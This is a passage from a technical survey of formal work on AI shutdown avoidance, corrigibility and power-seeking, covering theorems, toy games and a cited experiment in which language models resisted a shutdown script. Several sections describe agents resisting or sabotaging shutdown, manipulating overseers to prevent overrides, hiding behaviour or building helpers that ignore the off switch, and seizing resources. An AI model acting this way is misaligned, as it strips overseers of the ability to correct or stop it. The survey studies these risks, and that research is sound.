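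With imperfect learning or planning, the bound on the chance of a violation grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.05 and there are ten rounds, the bound contains a factor of more than 500 billion, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny. The bound on loss of control is also weak: across 100 rounds without a violation, it shows only that the chance of the meter passing 0.5 is at most 99.9%. The guarantee of net benefit requires the worst average task payoff to be at least as large as the maximum payoff. This is possible only if the two are equal, and the formula then allows no error.

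The theorem also assumes that every new agent inherits the same five scores. If an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general procedure can determine whether the result will ever break the rules. Nayebi proves this by showing how to build, from any computer program, an agent that breaks the rules if the program eventually stops and does nothing otherwise. A procedure that could classify every such agent could also determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This doesn't prevent somebody from proving that a particular agent is safe.

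Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, because a verifier can simulate the agent repeatedly and count violations. Nayebi proposes such a test, with noise added to protect private data. An agent passes if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. The test can distinguish an agent that always misbehaves within those steps from one that never does, but an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs could pass.

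## Is shutdown avoidance general, or does it depend on how being off is valued?

The original off-switch game set the value of being off to 0, and Nayebi's impossibility argument gave the agent 0 reward at every step after shutdown. Both were modelling choices, and other values could have made the agent indifferent to its switch or keen to use it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems without fixing the value of being off, which helps separate that value's effect on shutdown avoidance from the effect of rationality.

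### A preference in either direction

The first is the theorem that Thorstad sets out, about an agent that can lower the chance of a press of its shutdown button, raise it or leave it alone. The agent's action changes only the odds between two lotteries over possible lives, one with a press and one without. In full, the theorem assumes that the agent

- ranks two lotteries the same way whatever other lotteries are available
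- values each action by predicting what it would choose at the next step
- doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button
- doesn't care if probability moves between outcomes it values equally
- has transitive preferences
- prefers one lottery to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Suppose the agent prefers the lottery without a press. Because it doesn't care about tampering, the action that came before doesn't change how good either lottery is to it. The fourth assumption extends this indifference from single lives to lotteries over them. Each action therefore amounts to a choice of probabilities over the same two lotteries, which the agent can work out by looking one step ahead. The last assumption makes it prefer the smallest chance of a press, and transitivity lets it compare the three actions despite their different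 histories. It therefore reliably tries to prevent a press. If it prefers the lottery after a press, the same steps lead it to try to cause one.

This proof does not address what being off is like. To conclude that agents will usually interfere with the button, we need to know how often they have a preference about whether it is pressed. We also need to know whether they prefer it pressed or unpressed before we can conclude that they will avoid shutdown.

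Thornley's second theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference between a short life and a long one. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, in which case the smallest improvement to either would break the tie. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a life that is either short or long, and prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. The theorem doesn't determine which life the agent prefers in the other pairs. If the agent cares only about the number of facts, it prefers the long life in 15 pairs and the short life in 15.

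The third theorem shows that patient agents will give up something now to get a later outcome they prefer. Suppose an agent would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If it is indifferent between being off at that step and spending the step discovering nothing, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. It avoids shutdown because it treats being off as equivalent to an unproductive step. By the same theorem, an agent that prefers shutdown to carrying on may sacrifice some of its present goal to bring shutdown about.

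### Where the value of being off comes from

In the MDPs of Turner and colleagues, the off state has its own reward, which can be the best or the worst. Any tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes only from the number of places where the agent can settle while on.

Thorstad discusses a version by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that starts from a trained agent. Training constrains the agent's rewards in the states it visited but leaves them free everywhere else. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where shutdown is optimal under one of the reward functions that fit its training. Swapping the off state's reward with that of another unvisited state that the agent can keep returning to gives a function that fits the training equally well, but under which shutdown is no longer optimal if the agent is patient enough. If there are many such states, shutdown is optimal under only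 a small share of the reward functions that fit the training.

The model assigns equal probability to all these reward functions, an assumption Thorstad rejects. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a system may have learned something about shutdown requests that applies to new ones.

Research on universal artificial intelligence sets the value of being off less explicitly. It studies AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every environment a computer program could generate and more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can therefore add up to less than 1.

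Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it neither observes nor acts. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. This 0 follows from adding up rewards only while the agent receives them, so nobody has to write it into the model.

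Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.4 at every step of its life. The discounted total is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so living is better than death, which is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward but leave death at 0, living is worth −0.6 × 10 = −6, so the robot seeks death.

| | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | 4 | −6 |
| Death as missing probability | 0 | 0 |
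| Off state inside an MDP | 0 | −10 |

In an MDP without termination, the same shift does not change the ranking of policies. The robot continues to collect a reward in the off state, so the shift lowers every policy's return by exactly 10. Martin and colleagues' agent changes its behaviour because the shift does not apply to the one outcome that has no explicit reward.

They prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided it can expect something better than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it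 a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a further problem. It can never observe its own death, so it can take too little care even if it wants to survive. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether each step carries a 10% chance of death or none. After it survives 20 steps, the odds that the environment is dangerous fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, and its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step falls to about 1%, even if the true figure is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to zero along the course of action it takes, even if the risk is real. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, its survival gives it no evidence that jumping is safe.

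### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is just as natural to interpret missing probability as ignorance as it is to interpret it as death. On this view, when a hypothesis stops making predictions, the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the agent's history, so many complete probability distributions are compatible with what the agent believes.

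Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across these distributions, which they compute with the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so this method gives the same values as treating missing probability as death.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is treated as death, all rewards from then on count as 0, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the agent assumes it will receive the lowest possible reward, which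 is 1, at every step from then on. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, which is better than playing safe.

Treating missing probability as ignorance also removes the effect of the reward shift. If the robot's rewards originally ranged from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 makes the worst continuation −1 forever, worth −10 in total. The robot still prefers living, which is worth −6. More generally, this pessimistic agent never strictly prefers an action after which its predictions are certain to stop, because it values that action at the worst continuation and no alternative can be worse. The direction of its preference no longer depends on where the modeller sets zero on the reward scale, but it does depend on the agent expecting the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

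They also replace rewards with general utility functions. If missing probability means death, the modeller has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. A robot could then prefer a history that ends just after it finishes a job to any longer one. The Choquet integral cannot represent this preference, because it never assigns a finite history a higher value than its worst continuation. Under the death interpretation, then, whether a rational agent with a general utility function prefers survival or death depends on the utilities assigned to finite histories.

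Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Under the ignorance interpretation, a program can approximate the values from below in conditions where this may not be possible under the death interpretation. This makes the values easier to work with, but it gives no reason to think that real agents would value shutdown that way.

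### Compensating the agent for shutdown

If a preference in either direction leads to interference, a designer might try to make the two lotteries equally good. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function that keeps it indifferent to a press. Suppose the robot's future is worth 10 without a press and 4 after one. A correction of 6 after a press makes both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by preventing or causing one. The correction has to change with the circumstances, and Thornley points out that such an agent violates the first theorem's assumption that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.

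Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but reports that Soares and colleagues (2015) found various ways in which these agents fail to be shutdownable. In the example, the robot has nothing against being off, but it would still disconnect the button if doing so saved battery power worth 0.1, because its future without a press would then be worth 10.1, compared with 10 if it left the button connected. It would also build a helper that ignores the button if that took slightly fewer resources than building one that obeys.

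*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a blog post, lists three features that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute seems to have had most trouble combining: the agent doesn't want to manipulate the shutdown button, it responds to the button, and it wants any agents it creates to do the same. *Human Control* (2023) includes part of the last requirement in its definition of shutdown, which covers the system and any subagents, so a robot that switches itself off but leaves a helper running has not shut down. It also separates the system's decision to obey from whether shutdown happens.

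### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness instead. The proposed agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Preferring an option here means reliably choosing it, and lacking a preference means choosing at random. The fact-finding agent would choose at random between a short life with 4 facts and a long life with either 4 or 5 facts, but would reliably choose the long life with 5 over the long life with 4. No single utility function can represent this pattern, because the short life would need the same utility as both long lives.

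Thornley argues that this agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because resisting and not resisting both leave some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries over the same lengths. A further condition is that it won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. Similarly, someone with no preference among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

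In Thornley's main example, an agent wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make the other 2. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if its life is short, and 3 rather than 2 if its life is long, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is of no use to anyone.

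This result holds only if the agent prefers not resisting at some length of life and doesn't prefer resisting at any other. Thornley expects this to be true in almost all situations, since the agent could usually put the time and energy spent on resistance towards its goal. But an agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that spot is the most convenient. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in a long life after resisting. Neither option is then better at both lengths. Thornley replies that such an agent would prefer to resist with very few resources, because surviving after so little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. Its attempt would therefore hardly ever succeed.

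In this proposal, unusually, partial observability helps designers produce the random choices they want. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so training in one may teach the agent to choose the same length every time. Thornley's training method lowers the reward for repeating a length and prevents the agent from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent can't deliberately alternate, so its best policy is to choose at random.

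Thornley extends the argument to an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Such an agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now, and another earns $3 at the next step, but only if the agent survives until then. If dollars count equally in the short and long lives, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. But if the investment pays only $1.50, the agent takes the dollar now, even when its chance of surviving is 99% and the investment is worth almost $1.49 on average. Designers can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, but these weights do not adjust to the actual risk of shutdown.

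Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax. Suppose a game offers one coin if it ends early and 100 if the agent extends it. An agent trained to choose each length equally often collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100, and the gap grows with the number of coins in the longer game. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, while ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

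The comparison shows a loss to the user, but not necessarily a mistake by the agent. Thornley answers similar examples by arguing that this reasoning goes wrong for people because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The proposed agent has no such preference between a long life with fewer paperclips and a short life with more, though the user may well have one.

### Is shutdown a loss for most goals?

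Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for a general direction without drawing goals at random. If an agent needs to keep running to achieve its goal, a human override before it finishes normally sets it back. Let X be how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the chance of an override and L the average loss from one. The agent then expects

X − vL

If X is 10, L is 8 and v is 25%, then X − vL is 8. Lowering v to 5% raises it to 9.6, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 1.6 to make the change. The calculation is the same whether the goal concerns paperclips or prime numbers.

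Clark grants that Gallow found no bias towards self-preservation among random desires, but argues that this doesn't affect the calculation, because the loss comes from the goal itself. Clark reaches this conclusion by restricting which goals count. A robot rewarded for being off doesn't need to keep running, so it falls outside Clark's claim, whereas Turner and colleagues count it as one member of an orbit. Clark also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, such as Thornley's, and goals that an agent can achieve by starting an irreversible process that then continues without the agent. Clark describes the claim, with all its conditions, as nearly analytic.

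The most restrictive condition is that the agent must not expect overrides to teach it anything about its goal or catch its mistakes. Suppose half of all overrides interrupt good work at a loss of 8, and the other half prevent errors that would have lost 12. The average override then gains the agent 2, so making overrides less likely would leave it worse off. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses in such cases, as it can when a robot is unsure what the human wants.

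Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can make an agent prefer being off, even if it would otherwise stay on. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request is evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4. After an urgent request, it sees a 10% chance that continuing will cause a disaster worth −100. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent prefers to be off. The theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about its own shutdown. If the agent also cares about respecting the request, it is no longer indifferent to tampering, so the theorem doesn't apply.

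Thornley doubts that designers could rely on an agent's aversion to tampering with its shutdown button. An agent that learns not to block the button may still hide its behaviour, mislead people or build a decoy button, and an aversion that was strong enough during training may fail when the agent has more to gain. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, and a system can fall short of what people want without being that indifferent to them.

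Clark's argument about benevolent goals suggests that concern for human welfare may not be enough. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to eliminate humanity, but it may still have reason to stop people from overriding it. Suppose 100 people oversee an agent that serves a million, and it aims to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, with each person's starting at 1. If it manipulated the overseers so thoroughly that they lost all their welfare, the total would fall by 100, or 0.01%. The agent would still gain if having fewer overrides raised the total by more than that.

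The calculation fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulation, or if everyone is worse off when the overseers lose control. It may also fail if the agent values the overseers' corrections. These exceptions overlap with the attitudes Thorstad expects a reasonably trained agent to have. The disagreement is therefore largely about which goals and beliefs training produces. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how often agents will treat their goals as settled.

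Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that tested 13 language models. The models were solving a series of mathematics problems when they learned that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

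Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request problems. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the original behaviour. The task involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about what such models would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

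## Do more options and resources still help when other agents respond?

In many of the models so far, an agent prefers to stay on because it then has more options. For an agent alone in a fixed environment, extra options can't hurt. If the best thing a robot can do is worth 10 and it gains another option worth x, its best attainable value becomes the larger of 10 and x. This holds for every goal, and it holds when the options are lotteries, so it covers POMDPs as well as MDPs. The only conditions are that the agent gives nothing up to have the new option and that the outcomes of the old options stay the same.

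Other agents can break the second condition. If they see the new option and change their behavior in response, the old options may no longer lead to the same outcomes.

### Locking the steering

In the game of Chicken, two robots drive towards each other down a corridor, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first robot's payoff:

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
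|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the second robot swerves with probability p, the first robot's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) from swerving and 4p from going straight. These are equal when p is 1/2, so in one equilibrium each robot swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.

If the first robot visibly locks its steering before they start, it can only go straight. The second robot then gets 1 if it swerves and 0 if it doesn't, so it swerves, and the first robot gets 4. The first robot has doubled its payoff by giving up an option. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such commitments as a bargaining tactic in the 1950s.

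The first robot gains only because the second responds to the lock. If the second robot doesn't notice the lock and still swerves half the time, the first robot gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2 again. If both lock their steering, they crash. The size of the gain also depends on which equilibrium the robots would otherwise have played. Chicken has two more equilibria, in which one robot always swerves and the other always goes straight, and a robot that already expected the other to swerve gains nothing from the lock.

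Free information can harm the agent that receives it, for the same reason. If the second robot can't see the lock, the first gains nothing by using it, so both can still expect 2. If the second robot can see the lock, and the first knows this, the second ends up with 1.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals will acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates a pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Nothing is random, and the agent knows all the rules.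 Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state, and it picks the strategy with the highest utility.

The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. For example, a robot may care about the shelves it builds in the workshop but be indifferent to the store, which contains batteries. The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a course of action in a region that produces new resources without permanently using any up. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it.

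Under their first theorem, if a region the agent is indifferent to offers a "cheap lunch" that needs only resources an optimal strategy leaves free, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This result is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone. Under the second theorem, every optimal strategy takes something from the region if the new resources also let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

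The proof compares two strategies. The first takes nothing from the store, so it achieves at most u elsewhere, the best the robot can do without the store's resources. The second takes the batteries and achieves more than u elsewhere. The state of the store adds the same amount to both totals, so the first strategy can't be optimal.

A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent still takes resources if they improve the result elsewhere by more than Δ, the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the batteries let the robot build shelves worth 5, it takes them even if it values a tidy store at 3. If it values a tidy store at 6, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will take them.

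An agent that cares about a region can still destroy what other people want there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, where the agent can burn any bit for a unit of energy and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region containing 0110 and want it to stay that way, while another region contains 0000. An agent that values only 1s in the other region burns all four of the people's bits to produce them. An agent that values only 1s in the people's region also destroys their pattern, because it burns bits from the other region to turn 0110 into 1111.

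Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful agent would leave humanity alone because space contains far more energy than Earth. They point out that the agent could take both. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so the agent would leave this energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than the energy is worth.

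This answer assumes that the agent acts in every region at every step, so work in one region never delays work in another. An agent with limited time might gain more by working elsewhere than by stripping a poor region. The second theorem also doesn't apply if the agent has no use for more resources. For example, a robot that has already filled the workshop with shelves has no reason to take the batteries.

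### When the owner can trade, resist or plan ahead

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are never detrimental, because they can only add to an agent's freedom of action. Their model makes this true. The agent can leave any resource unallocated, and unallocated resources stay in the pool forever, so nobody can steal them. Each region changes only in response to its own state and the agent's actions there, so the caretaker can put up a fixed resistance inside the store but can't respond to a theft there by bolting the workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model covers other agents only as far as the agent can predict the results of its actions, as with any other part of the environment.

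Within these limits, trading is just another action. Suppose the robot can do odd jobs for the caretaker in exchange for batteries, for a net gain of 5. It could also seize batteries worth 10, but it would lose 7 in the struggle, so it trades. If it becomes stronger and would lose only 2, it seizes them. Some earlier writers argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while a system gains more by trading than by using force, which may not be true of a machine much more powerful than humanity.

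An extra option can leave the robot worse off when the caretaker plans ahead. Suppose the caretaker decides in the morning whether to stock the store with batteries. A trade is worth 3 to the caretaker, a theft −10 and an empty store 0. A robot that can't break in will trade, so the caretaker stocks the store and the robot gets 5. If the robot has a crowbar that makes theft worth 8 to it, the caretaker expects a theft and leaves the store empty, so the robot gets nothing.

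The crowbar is free and would be useful whenever the store was full, but the robot is worse off having it if the caretaker knows. The robot should therefore throw it away in front of the caretaker. Bostrom's agent would solve the same problem by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. A crowbar is still worth having if the caretaker doesn't know about it.

### Games with a fixed total

Chicken and the battery trade both mix common and opposed interests. Neither robot wants a crash, and both the robot and the caretaker gain from trade. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a free option again cannot hurt the player who has it. Suppose the robot hides in one of two rooms and the caretaker searches one of them. The robot gets 1 if it stays hidden, and the caretaker gets 1 if it finds the robot. The payoffs always total 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Both players should choose a room at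 random, and each then expects 1/2.

With a third room to hide in, the robot's expected payoff rises to 2/3 and the caretaker's falls to 1/3. In any finite game of this kind, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. An extra option can't lower that guarantee, because the player can ignore it. At the other extreme, if two players share one payoff and follow an optimal policy pair, an extra option can't lower their payoff either, because they can also ignore it.

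*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to Bayesian games. In these games, each player privately learns its type, such as which goal it has, and then all players act at once. A player's POWER is the highest expected payoff it could get while the other players' strategies stay fixed, averaged over its possible types. Turner first considered measuring what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts to stop it, but decided this wasn't quite right.

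Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game with total c,

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … ≥ c

with equality exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs that players actually expect add up to c. Each player's POWER is at least what it expects, because POWER is the best it could do, so the sum can't be below c. It equals c only if every player is already doing the best it can for each of its types, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

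Stavrianos explains that the sum of the players' POWER counts some reward twice when they are not in equilibrium. Suppose the robot hides in the workshop 80% of the time and the caretaker searches one of the two rooms at random. The robot's POWER is 0.5. The caretaker could find the robot 80% of the time by always searching the workshop, so the caretaker's POWER is 0.8 and the total is 1.3. If the robot starts hiding at random, its own POWER stays the same but the caretaker's falls to 0.5, because the robot's play no longer contains a mistake to exploit.

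One commenter objected that this makes total POWER greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner saw no problem, because two chess beginners really do each have an opportunity to win that two experts don't.

Stavrianos hopes for a more general principle, which he calls power-scarcity, that one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. The theorem doesn't establish this outside constant-sum games, because its proof relies on the actual payoffs having a fixed total. In Chicken, each robot's POWER is 2 at the equilibrium where both choose at random, for a total of 4. At the equilibria where one swerves and the other goes straight, the total is 5. Both robots can even gain power at once, since the most each could get by changing its own strategy is 1 if both always go straight and 4 if both always swerve.

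With three or more players, two of them can share an interest even when the total payoff is constant. For example, adding an insurer who pays both robots' winnings makes Chicken a constant-sum game, but both robots still want to avoid a crash.

Stavrianos's follow-up, *Game Theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), looks for a measure of how far players' interests agree. It takes the highest total payoff in any single outcome and subtracts the sum of each player's highest possible payoff. The result is 0 when all players have the same payoffs. For Chicken, it is 6 − 8 = −2. Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, also scores 0 − 2 = −2. Doubling every payoff in Chicken changes its score to −4 without changing how anyone should play. Stavrianos doesn't present the measure as final and leaves its connection to POWER open.

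The definition of POWER also leaves out the advantage of locking the steering in Chicken, because it holds the other players' strategies fixed. While those strategies are fixed, extra options can never reduce a player's POWER. Turner describes committing first in Chicken as a kind of power over other players that this work doesn't try to capture.

### Experiments with a human who has stopped learning

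No comparable theorem covers games between pure conflict and full agreement, but there is some experimental evidence. Harris and Suo (2022) measured POWER for a simulated human and a machine that share a grid, in *Instrumental convergence* and two earlier blog posts. In the simplest case, the grid is 3 by 3 and both players can occupy the same cell, so there are 81 joint states. The players move at the same time, and each has a reward for every joint state, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

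Harris and Suo first let the human learn the best policy for its rewards while the machine moves at random. They then freeze the human's policy and let the machine learn its best response. This represents a machine that learns so much faster than people that their behavior barely changes in the meantime. They repeat the process with many pairs of reward functions and average each player's results to get its POWER in each joint state. The human's average uses the frozen policy, which is no longer the best response to what the machine does.

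When the two players have identical rewards, they have identical POWER in every state. The human's POWER is then slightly higher when the machine is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914). When their rewards are independent, the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states is about −0.5, so states that give the machine more POWER tend to give the human less, even though their goals are unrelated.

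Harris and Suo tested how much agreement would remove this conflict by giving the players identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the players' POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. This threshold depends strongly on the way of mixing the two cases. Correlation is also a crude measure of agreement, because it can be high even if the machine's favourite outcomes are the human's worst.

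A one-step version of the game shows how players with unrelated goals can be in conflict even when they can't block each other's way. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells. If the machine has only one cell available, the human picks the better of two rewards and gets 2/3 on average. If the machine has two cells, the human doesn't know which one it will choose, so the human picks the cell with the better average over the machine's two moves and gets only about 0.62. The machine knows what the human will do, so it gets 2/3 with two cells and 1/2 with one, however many cells the human has. If we also include the cases where the human has only one cell, the correlation between their POWERs is about −0.17.

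The conflict in this example requires rewards that depend on both players' positions. If each player's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other, so the human's POWER would be the same wherever the machine stood, and the correlation on the 3-by-3 grid would be zero. It also matters that the human chooses without seeing the machine's move. In the one-step game, a human who saw that move first would get 2/3 whether the machine had one cell or two.

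Harris and Suo also used a larger maze with 31 open cells, and in some runs they added a physical interaction by forbidding the players to occupy the same cell. All these runs used independent rewards. The correlations between the players' POWERs were as follows:

| | Players can overlap | Players can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

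The new rule reduces conflict between short-sighted players because both lose options when they are adjacent, so both have reason to keep apart. But it increases conflict between far-sighted players. The machine has its highest POWER in states where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER is low there. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

A real person might learn to stay out of the corridor, but the simulated human can't, because it never adapts to the machine. The machine also knows the human's policy perfectly. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen between two agents that share a goal but know little about each other. Each might protect itself in case the other failed, and they might compete for the means to do so.

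Harris and Suo describe their results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. But the results concern how much states are worth on average, and an agent's best action doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER. Harris and Suo acknowledge that they rely on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. They also report that the policy the machine follows while the human is learning affects the results fairly strongly.

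### An off-switch game for two machines

The original off-switch game had one machine, which only had to consider whether the human's judgement was better than its own. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine. Each machine can take one of two actions itself or ask the human to choose for it. The human makes the best choice with probability p and the worst one otherwise, and doesn't think strategically about the machines.

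In one of their cases, the machines always share the same payoff. Suppose two robots each choose between the workshop and the store. If both go to the workshop they get 3, and if both go to the store they get 2. If they split up, they get 4 when the right robot is in the workshop and 1 when the wrong one is, and they think each robot is equally likely to be the right one. Without help, the best they can do is go to the workshop together. If both ask a human who is right with probability p, they expect 4p + (1 − p). Each robot should ask whenever p is above 2/3, whatever the other does. As with one machine, the robots defer more to a more reliable human.

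This pattern can reverse when the robots may have conflicting interests. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that each does best by going to the workshop, whatever the other does. Otherwise, the first robot wants to be in a different room from the second, and the second wants to be in the same room as the first. With the payoffs that Dable-Heath and colleagues use, both robots always ask the human when p is above 80%. Between 60% and 80%, however, the second robot asks less often as the human becomes more reliable. It asks 87.5% of the time when p is 65%, but only 62.5% when p is 75%.

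In this range, the first robot chooses at random between asking and going to the workshop, and the second chooses at random between asking and going to the store. The first robot will randomize only if both options are equally good for it. A more reliable human makes asking more attractive to the first robot. The second robot then has to go to the store more often, which makes going to the workshop without asking equally attractive to the first. The second robot's rate of asking therefore depends on the first robot's payoffs, not directly on how useful the human is to the second.

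If both robots ask during the chase and the human chooses well, the model gives each robot its best payoff of 4. No single choice could do this, because the payoffs in every outcome of the chase add up to 5. The model fits robots that each expect the human to take their side, and it is unclear whether the reversal would still occur if the human could not give both robots their best payoff.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a defender that can ask the human for help against an adversary, whose move the human sees before advising. As in the off-switch game with one machine, asking is better than acting alone if the human's error rate is below L/(G + L). But G and L are now measured by comparing the defender's action with its other action, not with being off. A defender that isn't sure which action is best should therefore always ask a human who never errs, and it never gains by asking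 one who chooses at random.

The adversary in this model doesn't know that the defender can ask a human, which matters in games such as Chicken. An adversary that expects an ordinary opponent swerves half the time. A perfect human then tells the defender to go straight when the adversary swerves and to swerve when it doesn't, so the defender gets 4 or 1, an average of 2.5, compared with 2 if it played alone. But an adversary that knows the defender always asks will go straight every time, and the defender will get 1.

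## Will an agent that can be overridden or rewritten protect its policy and goals?

The robots in the last section could lock their steering or throw away a crowbar, but nothing could change their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that even an agent able to change its own goals would usually keep them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that this argument holds for only one of three natural ways of valuing the future.

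In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy the agent will follow at the next step. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can make any rewrite at any time. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent discounts later steps by γ.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

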